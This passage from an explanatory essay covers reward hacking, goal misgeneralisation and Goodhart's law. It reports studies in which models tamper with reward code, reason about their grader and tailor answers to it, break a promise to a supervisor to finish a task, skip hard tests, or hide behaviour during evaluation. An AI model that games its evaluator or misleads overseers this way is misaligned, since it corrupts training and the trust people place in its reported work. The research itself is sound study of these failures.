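The coin had little influence on the agents. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't perceive the coin would miss it by chance, and their agents missed it only somewhat less often. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents scored almost the same with a visible coin as with an invisible one.

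Changing the levels corrected the behaviour without altering the reward function. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made a large difference. In the repeat experiment, agents could find the coin anywhere after training on levels that varied its position only within the last fifth of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) also describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin after further training on levels with moved coins, although it received no reward information there.

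The experiment also showed that two networks can learn different cues from the same correct reward in a single training run. Langosco and colleagues trained a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The critic gave high values to the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and passed through the wall in all 114 attempts that reached it. The critic is a kind of evaluator, and its estimates were wrong on the new levels even though it had learned from a correct reward.

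An agent can keep following a cue even as its score falls. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, earning points for correct visits and losing them for wrong ones. In training, it often had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly. Its inputs included the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop. An agent exploiting its reward would not have kept following the partner, since doing so now earned penalties.

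These were all game-like environments, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model with access to web search and a Python interpreter (*Spurious Tool Use*, 2026). They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where search is useful, and 500 maths problems, where Python is useful. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In each training run, they added one irrelevant cue, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index, to every question of one kind. They then gave the model maths problems with and without the cue and counted its searches.

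In training, the cue appeared only with factual questions. The table shows by how many percentage points it then raised the rate of searching on maths problems. DeepMath and GSM8K are sets of maths problems, and the training problems came from DeepMath.

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web-index label | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| Reference tag | 7.7 | 20.1 |

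In the most extreme case, the model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems with the cue and 0.9% without it. After training without cues, adding the same cue raised searching by only 1.4 points. Yang and colleagues also made the answer-tag cue less reliable in training. The effect persisted when at least 80% of the examples with the cue were factual questions, but vanished at 70%.

Cues that suggested programming had no comparable effect on the use of Python. Yang and colleagues link this to how well the model had learned each task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. The wording of the cue also mattered, since programming cues attached to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. These explanations are tentative because the study used one 7-billion-parameter model and trained it once per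 condition. The study still shows that reinforcement learning with a sound reward can teach a language model to act on an irrelevant cue.

Many of the extra searches did little harm. The model solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems with the web-index label and 84.4% without it. It could search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so the failure would hardly have affected its score under the original evaluator. Langosco and colleagues' expectation that a wrong goal leads to low scores therefore doesn't always hold. Regrading the training answers still gives the right verdict, because their scores would not change.

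Yang and colleagues nearly eliminated the searches by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a second language model labelled unnecessary. They report the penalty's effect only on maths problems, so the trained model may have learned when to search, or just to search less.

### Classifiers that learn from wrong labels

Classifiers can also end up on the exploit side, if their labels are wrong. Whether they do depends on the kind of error. Let $y$ be the true label and $\tilde y$ the recorded one, and suppose that labellers flip each label at random with the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half. Then

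$$\Pr(\tilde y=1\mid x)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\Pr(y=1\mid x)$$

The right-hand side rises with the true probability, so the rule that best predicts the recorded labels still ranks cases in the correct order. Random errors make learning slower and less certain without leading to a different rule. Systematic errors do lead to a different rule, because a network can predict them from the input. Cross-entropy training pushes the network's output towards $\Pr(\tilde y=1\mid x)$, which reflects the labellers' habits.

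Mount Sinai may have introduced such errors by more readily labelling possible pneumonia as pneumonia. In a hypothetical case, two hospitals each have 100 patients with ambiguous scans, 40 of whom have pneumonia. The first hospital labels all 100 scans positive and the second labels all 100 negative. A network that only recognises the hospital matches all 200 labels, while a flawless diagnostician matches 40 at the first hospital and 60 at the second, or half the total. Regrading against the correct diagnoses would reverse their scores, so the network's reliance on the hospital counts as an exploit here, although the network takes no actions and has no influence on its data.

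It is hard to tell how much of the real hospital effect came from labelling in this way. Zech's team equalised the disease rates using the recorded labels, so that experiment could not separate a difference in patients from a difference in labelling. The pneumonia network may well have learned both a shortcut and an exploit from the same cue.

The robot hand is also partly a case of supervised learning from wrong labels. Krakovna and colleagues note that human feedback can cause errors in a reward model. In the grasping task, people's mistaken judgements served as the labels. A reward model that reproduced those mistakes did well on its own training signal, and the hand then learned from that model's scores.

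Language models offer more realistic but less certain examples. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats their falsehoods as possible specification gaming but acknowledges that the case is unclear. One argument for calling them specification gaming is that a model trained to predict human writing scores better by repeating a common misconception than by correcting it when the original text contained the misconception.

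InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, is harder to classify. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery shop, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training contained few harmful questions. If so, the feedback was correct but the model learned to give informative answers even when they were harmful, which is goal misgeneralisation. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was wrong from the designers' point of view. One of the model's developers guessed that different labellers would have judged such answers differently. Shah and colleagues leave the question open, and only the training records could settle it.

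*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can also contribute to a single failure. Shah and colleagues (2025) give the experiment by Denison's group as an example. Rewarding flattery was a mistake in the specification, and the model sometimes went from flattery to tampering with the reward code because of how it generalised.

### Is the dataset part of the specification?

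A critic might reply that designers choose the data as well as the scoring rule, so a badly chosen dataset is a badly specified task. Krakovna and colleagues support this view by defining task specification to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward function. By that definition, always placing the coin at the end of the level misspecified the task in CoinRun, and so did pooling patients from hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. Shortcuts would then be a form of specification gaming.

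Krakovna and colleagues don't apply the definition to classifiers in their article, and all the AI systems they describe as gaming a specification are agents. They had also collected about 60 examples in a catalogue, which had grown to more than 70 by the 2023 review. Finding a classifier in that catalogue would show how its compilers use the term, but not whether the classifier's labels were right. The term's scope has also shifted. Four of the article's nine authors later helped write the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation, which describes CoinRun's problem as one that can arise even when the specification is correct.

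The broad definition is reasonable, but it covers both specifications that cause wrong scores in training and specifications that don't. Faults in an environment can be of either kind. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a simulator bug made possible. A judge who wanted walking would give the sliding a lower score, so this was an exploit, and it came from the environment. In CoinRun the fault was also in the environment, but a judge would not change any of the training scores.

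The word "underspecified" can obscure this difference. Krakovna and colleagues say the Lego task needed further conditions, such as the top of the brick being above its bottom, and leaving out a condition is a kind of underspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise says that misspecified goals often result from underspecification. The comparison depends on whether the missing condition affected the score of anything the system did in training, as it did in the Lego task but not in CoinRun.

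The critic is right that the usual distinction breaks down in one kind of case. Suppose CoinRun's designers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for reaching the end wall instead of the coin. If the coin was always beside the wall, and the level ended at the same moment under either reward, the agent would have received the same points for the same behaviour. Training depends on the reward function only through those points, so it would have produced the same agent. The difference between the correct reward function and the mistaken one therefore cannot explain anything about what the agent learned.

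Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a misspecified reward can produce failures like this. Under regrading, both versions count as shortcuts because no training score changes. The difference between them appears only when someone moves the coin. An agent that runs past it then gets a low score from the original reward function but a full score from the mistaken one.

### Right answers by an unintended method

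The result of regrading also depends on what the judge grades. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call solution hacking, in which a language model answers a science problem correctly but avoids the reasoning the problem is supposed to test. At an essential step, the model replaces that reasoning with something like a guess or a numerical search that doesn't establish the answer. A solution can use a different method from the reference solution without counting as hacked, provided experts would accept the method.

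Their automatic judge found hacking in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to olympiad problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from HLE, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers that received credit were hacked. Removing hacked answers can change which model looks better. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Kimi-K3 (48.1% against 46.9%), but lower once Ren and colleagues removed the hacked answers (38.0% against 41.7%).

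These figures depend on a fallible judge. Ren and colleagues had 300 solutions labeled, each by one expert, and their judge matched the expert's label 75.4% of the time. It caught 61% of the solutions that experts had called hacked, so they describe their rates as lower bounds. But the same figures imply that experts had accepted about a third of the solutions it flagged. The overall rates may therefore be too low even though many individual flags are wrong.

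In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because a numerical search replaced number-theoretic reasoning, and they say the model verified only that its candidate matched the product. But every whole number above one has exactly one prime factorisation, so a match proves that the answer is correct and the only one. The only remaining objection is that the problem was meant to test number-theoretic reasoning rather than the ability to find the answer.

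The study concerns evaluation, so it doesn't show that training rewarded such solutions. But Yang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for tool use commonly rewards only the final answer, and a model trained that way on the primes problem would get full reward for the search. The score would stay the same if a judge regraded the answer, but it would fall if the judge wanted number theory and regraded the derivation, and the search would then count as an exploit.

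Grading the method in every case would erase the distinction between shortcuts and exploits, because a correct diagnosis based on the hospital is also a right answer reached in the wrong way. The judge should therefore grade what the designers wanted the system to deliver. The pneumonia network's designers asked only for a probability. A written solution includes its derivation, so an examiner testing reasoning can fairly mark the prime search down, but someone who just needs the six primes has no reason to.

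## How closely the cue tracks the target, and what training does to that link

A classifier trains on fixed examples, so a cue can lower its loss only if the cue already predicts the label in those examples. An exploit can raise a policy's reward even if nothing in the existing data links the exploit to the intended target, as long as the policy can reach one kind of output that scores well. The strength of a cue in existing data therefore predicts shortcuts well but exploits poorly.

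### A mark that is right 95% of the time

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays, half are from patients with pneumonia, and the hospital's mark on the image agrees with the diagnosis in 950. A rule based only on the mark gets those 950 right and the other 50 wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. It will do about as well on new scans from the same hospitals, but its accuracy will fall to 50% at a clinic where the mark has no connection with the disease.

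To keep these results apart, researchers divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. Here that makes four groups. If $R_g(\theta)$ is the error rate in group $g$ and $q_g$ is the group's share of the data, two quantities summarise a classifier's errors:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\sum_g q_g\,R_g(\theta),\qquad R_{\max}(\theta)=\max_g R_g(\theta)$$

The rule that reads the mark has an average risk of 0.05 and a worst-group risk of 1. Ordinary training lowers only the average risk. Yang and colleagues use the gap between the two risks to measure how far a classifier relies on a shortcut.

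Suppose another network reads the lungs and is right 90% of the time in every group. Its worst-group risk is only 0.10, but so is its average risk. That average is twice the mark's, so training would favour the mark. Combining the two sources doesn't help much. If their errors are independent, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the mark when they disagree, so the most accurate diagnosis always follows the mark, and the lungs would affect only the network's confidence.

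A cue can also match the target perfectly. An earlier definition counted a correlation as spurious only if the feature was not predictive. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects this because a spurious correlation can have a coefficient of one. It calls a correlation spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the task as the designers intend it, however well the feature predicts the answer. If the mark agreed with all 1,000 diagnoses, two of the four groups would be empty and nobody could estimate the worst-group risk from the data. CoinRun is an example of a perfect cue, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

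The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection introduces. In nature, waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do, whereas a photographer's signature might appear only on the waterbird pictures in one collection. More careful sampling would remove the link with the signature but not the link with water.

### An evaluator that pays for length

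Now suppose that an evaluator scores answers by their quality $Q$ plus half their length $L$. In the existing answers, quality and length are independent, and each has a mean of zero and a variance of one. The score $S=Q+L/2$ then has a variance of 1.25, and its correlation with quality is

$$\operatorname{corr}(S,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25}}\approx 0.89$$

Designers who checked the evaluator on these answers would probably be satisfied. Length doesn't correlate with quality there, so a classifier learning to recognise good answers from correct labels would have no use for it. But the evaluator rewards length, so a policy that can add length freely raises its score by 5 when it adds 10 units, with no gain in quality.

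Selecting from the existing answers would have been much safer. If quality and length are normally distributed, answers that score 5 have an expected quality of 4, so most of their score comes from quality. Only about one answer in 260,000 scores that high. The policy gets the same score by making answers of ordinary quality 10 standard deviations longer than average, far beyond any length at which the designers checked the evaluator.

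Rechecking the correlation after training might not reveal the problem. If the policy adds the same 10 units of padding to every answer, score and quality still correlate at 0.89 among the new answers. If it pads only half of them, the correlation falls to 0.37. Comparing average quality before and after training is the reliable check.

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking occurs only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Padding that leaves quality unchanged doesn't meet this definition, but it would if readers disliked the extra length even slightly.

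In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes but reward average speed, which goes with short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. After reinforcement learning, the self-driving cars blocked the ramps onto the highway. Traffic on the highway sped up while the cars behind them stood still, and the true reward, minus the total commuting time, became about 25 times as negative. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on ordinary driving would contain almost no examples of the exploit. Optimising the proxy without restraint also reduced the true reward in the other four environments, which included a simulator for insulin dosing and a language model.

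Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how far designers can rely on a correlation. If $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations, satisfies

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's states and actions have moved from those of the base policy. A high correlation guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is large compared with this movement. In the length example, the subtracted term is at least as large as the proxy gain no matter how little the policy pads, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee of improvement.

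### Goodhart's law

Economists noticed this kind of failure long before machine learning. Charles Goodhart remarked, in the context of monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with that version and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

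*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms that Goodhart's law covers into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains how each could arise when a language model optimises against a reward model.

Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect correlation. Choosing high scores means choosing partly for quality and partly for whatever else raises the score, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019). If the error is independent of quality and both are normal, the share of a higher score that reflects quality is

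$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

In the length example this is 1/1.25, or 80%, so existing answers with a score of 5 have an expected quality of 4. Expected quality is lower than the score but still rises with it.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the outputs into a range where the old relationship between cue and target no longer holds. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the reward model's training data, but stop being better at lengths beyond any in that data.

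Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it more informative. This form shows most clearly how dataset shortcuts differ from exploits of a training signal. A classifier that predicts pneumonia from the hospital's mark only reads the mark, so its score doesn't depend on whether the mark causes pneumonia. A policy, by contrast, changes the length of its own answers, and the added length raises its score without improving their quality.

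In the adversarial form, someone deliberately games the metric. A trained system could do this only if it had some representation of how it was being scored.

The damage from selection depends on how often the evaluator makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, the effect is weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

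Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result for errors that are independent of true value. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, and true value is much less heavy-tailed, then average true value eventually returns to where it started as the required score rises. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit instead. They acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice. The result also assumes that outputs are selected from a fixed distribution. In the length example, a policy free to add length gains nothing in quality, even though all the tails are light.

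### Which proxies cannot go wrong

Skalse and colleagues ask which proxies would be safe whatever path training took. They consider a set of policies and two reward functions, with $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ as a policy's expected totals under each. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

and unhackable otherwise. Their illustration is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each room equally. If the proxy pays only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy pays equally for the attic and the bedroom, a plan with a higher score never cleans fewer rooms in total, so the pair is unhackable.

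That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and cleans nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5), although it cleans fewer rooms on average (0.6 against 1.5).

They generalise this with a theorem that a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank all the policies in the set identically. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of them reachable, a finite number of actions (at least two), and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set must contain an open subset, meaning some policy and every policy close enough to it in action probabilities. It need not include every random policy.

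Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and any open set of policies contains two that differ by such a change. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because the set of those policies also contains an open set. Safe and useful proxies still exist for any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently.

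The theorem does not show that training will find a harmful change, or that the harm will be large. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem's reasoning applies to classifiers as well as agents, because a classifier's expected accuracy is also a weighted sum of the probabilities it gives to the correct answers. A new hospital changes the weights, so some change to the classifier will usually raise its accuracy at the old hospitals and lower it at the new one.

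### Measuring the decline

Gao and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how a proxy fails as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and recorded the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

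They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far each had moved from the original policy, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for output distributions $P$ and $P_0$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

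With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the following curves fitted the true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In both formulas, true reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. The formulas imply that the whole gain is gone at twice the distance of the peak for best-of-$n$, and at about 2.7 times that distance for reinforcement learning. The team proposed the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it successfully at $n=60{,}000$.

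Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart alone would have left true reward rising. This is a reasonable reading of the curves, but they didn't test it separately. The small reward models had learned from the original policy's answers, and both they and the large model stayed fixed during optimisation. Only the policy's outputs changed, so the fall is direct evidence that optimisation can break a link that existed in the original data.

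The set-up uses a large reward model in place of human judges, so it leaves out the further error that arises when people are wrong about what they want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements of the answers followed the same formula as in reinforcement learning, and correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

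The role of the amount of data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The argument for the first term is short. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so at best they allow a policy to pick the best of those. The best of $2M$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the mean.

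To test this, they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve, which uses the square root of the logarithm of the data size, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. They increased the data 500-fold, which raises the square root of its logarithm by only about 40%. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

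Labelling the policy's new outputs should restore part of the link. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the true reward. Wang and colleagues cite this analysis as showing that retraining helps less with each round. This follows from the formula, since going from one round to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. However, the formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds, and Gao and colleagues left the experiment to future work.

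### An exploit has to happen before training can reward it

A classifier is more exposed than a policy in one respect, since every marked X-ray shows it the mark, whereas a policy has to produce an exploit before it can learn from it. If each attempt produces an exploit with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the exploit occurs in 1 in 10,000 attempts ($p$) and a training run makes 10,000 attempts ($n$), the chance of finding it at least once is about 63%, so more than a third of such runs would never find it. It takes about 30,000 attempts to raise the chance to 95%. If the exploit occurs once in a million attempts, the chance of finding it in 10,000 attempts is about 1%.

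In real training $p$ changes. It may fall as the policy settles on behaviour that already works and tries other things less often. If $p$ started at 1 in 10,000 and halved after every 1,000 attempts, the chance of finding the exploit within 10,000 attempts would be only 18%. $p$ can also rise, if the evaluator rewards a milder version of the exploit and training moves the policy towards the full one. Padding doesn't have to be found by chance, because answers already vary in length and the longer ones score slightly higher on average, so each update can make the next answers a little longer.

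Kwa and colleagues used an automated search to find sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored highly. The language model Llama 2 assigned the highest-scoring sequence they found a probability of roughly 1 in $10^{582}$ (a natural logarithm of about −1,340), so no feasible amount of sampling from Llama 2 would produce it.

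Kwa and colleagues also calculated that using the sequence in 1% of answers would add 13.35 units of KL divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Selecting ordinary answers with high scores would raise the reward far more for the same divergence. The search covered only one reward model, and training might still reach such outputs through a series of easier steps, but the result shows that an evaluator's mistakes can be harmless if the policy never comes close to producing the outputs that trigger them.

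Skalse and colleagues consider it a weakness of their definition that it treats all disagreements between two rewards alike. A robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. They suggest that future definitions account for how likely training is to encounter each policy. A hackable proxy would then be more dangerous the more easily training finds the policies it overrates.

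### A difference of degree

We can describe the pneumonia classifier as a policy too, which suggests that fixed data and data that a policy produces differ in degree rather than in kind. Each scan is a state, the two actions are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and the reward is 1 for matching the label. The label determines the reward for both actions, so if the labels are right, there is no exploit to find. A language model that writes 133 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can produce more than $10^{595}$ different answers. People can check only a tiny fraction of them, so the evaluator could misjudge far more answers. Other tasks can have any number of possible outputs between these extremes.

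A classifier can also alter its own future data. Suppose a hospital uses the network that reads the mark, and radiologists see its output before they write the reports that supply next year's labels. If they defer to the network in half of the cases where it is wrong, the mark will agree with 97.5% of the new labels but still only 95% of the true diagnoses. If the improved score leads them to defer in three quarters of those cases, agreement with the labels rises to 98.75%. The network's reliance on the mark began as a shortcut under correct labels, but it is now partly an exploit because some of the network's score comes from wrong labels it helped to produce.

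One remaining difference in mechanism is that reinforcement learning gives a policy credit for what its actions bring about later in the same attempt. When the hospital retrains its classifier, the loss function treats the new labels as fixed. The classifier may drift into confirming its own mistakes, but training doesn't favour a prediction for having influenced those labels.

Even this difference doesn't neatly divide classifiers from agents. An agent that learns only from a fixed record of other agents' behaviour has no influence on its data, much like an ordinary classifier. And if the hospital tried several networks for a year and kept the one that agreed best with the reports, it would be selecting partly for influence over the radiologists. The difference is therefore one of degree. It depends on how many different outputs a system can produce, how much it affects the data it is scored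 on, and whether anything selects it for those effects.

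## Whether the system has a model of its evaluator

The Lego agent did not need to represent its reward program to exploit a fault in it, because flips earned reward and training made rewarded actions more likely. The pneumonia network likewise did not need to represent the radiologists whose reports supplied its labels. Some language models, by contrast, infer what a scorer will check and tailor their output to it. This difference does not separate exploits from shortcuts, since the Lego agent is more like the pneumonia network in this respect than like those language models.

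### From accidental exploits to reasoning about the grader

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) makes a similar point about the boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. The agent steering it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant players to behave, so it could not have known that it was exploiting the game.

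An agent with a critic comes slightly closer to modelling its evaluator, since a critic predicts future reward. But as far as one can tell from its estimates, the CoinRun agent's critic only linked situations, such as the end of a level, to amounts of reward.

Behaving differently during a test doesn't show that a system has a model of its evaluator. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) mentions digital organisms (simple programs that copy themselves and evolve) that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during an evaluation and resume it afterwards. Selection can produce this without any reasoning, as long as some feature of the surroundings is different during the evaluation.

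A policy can also acquire habits that suit one particular evaluator. Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for traits that survive the evaluator's compression of preferences into a score, such as excessive length, deferential formatting and, in generated images, high-contrast artefacts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a programming example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model might learn to mark every difficult test as one to skip, without reasoning about the reward process, because training selected that habit for its fit with the evaluator. A classifier can pick up such a habit too, as the pneumonia network may have done from Mount Sinai's way of labelling.

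Explicit reasoning about the evaluator is different because the policy uses information about what will be checked to decide what to do. Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking and defines a reward-seeker as a model that represents its grader (a reward model, a test's scoring program or a monitor) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

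OpenAI has published similar reasoning from a model that had been instructed not to write code. The model considered whether there was any penalty for writing it, then noted that whoever inspected the conversation would see the code. Both teams picked their examples by hand, so the examples show that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A habit and a model of the evaluator can produce the same output while the evaluator stays the same. To distinguish them, researchers can change the evaluator, tell the system about the change, and see whether it adapts or keeps following the old cue. A habit should last until new rewards train it away, but a system that uses information about its evaluator can adapt before receiving any.

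Neither the pneumonia network nor the Lego agent had an input for information about how it was evaluated. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent did receive its rewards as an input, but it kept following its partner even as the rewards fell.

Højmark's team found that telling a language model in the prompt what its grader prefers is unreliable, because capable models recognise the set-up as a test. One model decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed the developer's instead. Another reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, though its answer looked like loyalty to users.

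The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), therefore describes a method that changes what the model has learned. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents written like news articles, textbooks and research papers. In one set, the grader preferred a feature $f$ of the output and a rival authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred its opposite. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The feature could be as trivial as which of two equivalent ways the model used to write a loop in Python.

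The rival authority matters because a single belief would leave the result ambiguous. A model that has read that graders like a certain kind of loop might infer that users like it too, or might write it more often simply because the documents mentioned it. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ that the rival authority prefers the opposite. In a simplified model, the system follows the grader in a share $g$ of cases and the rival in a share $d$, and otherwise follows a fixed habit that produces $f$ at rate $h$. The two rates are then $g+(1-g-d)h$ and $d+(1-g-d)h$, so the habit cancels out and the gap is $g-d$.

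The team applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish its programming task without it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise. In each column, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

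| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

On the simplified model, the late checkpoint followed the grader in 78% to 87% of cases, and the early checkpoint did so in 16% to 40%. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from documents about a grader that rewards honesty. This would make sense if the model already tended to act as though finishing the task was what earned reward. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more salient, which would explain why both lowered the early checkpoint's rate.

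On coding-style questions, the gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 evaluations, also tended to grow during training. Gaps between other authorities stayed fairly flat, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences. But the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the checkpoints are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

To check the method, the team trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, one of four kinds of coding test, each version's gaps favoured the authority it was trained to please.

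*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong post, disputes that such behaviour is aimed at anyone's approval. It argues that it is nearly impossible to get Anthropic's Claude Opus to do what an observation implies it should do to satisfy a user, or even to make a dumb judge think the user is satisfied, and that this is a sign that Opus is obeying an overpowering urge. A reply points to the experiments with o3. These answer the objection well for o3's late checkpoint, since a fixed urge to finish tasks would have persisted when the documents changed what the grader rewarded. They don't show what Opus was doing, and a model could respond to its grader on some tasks and act on habit in others. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs.

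### Two small models that rewrote their tests

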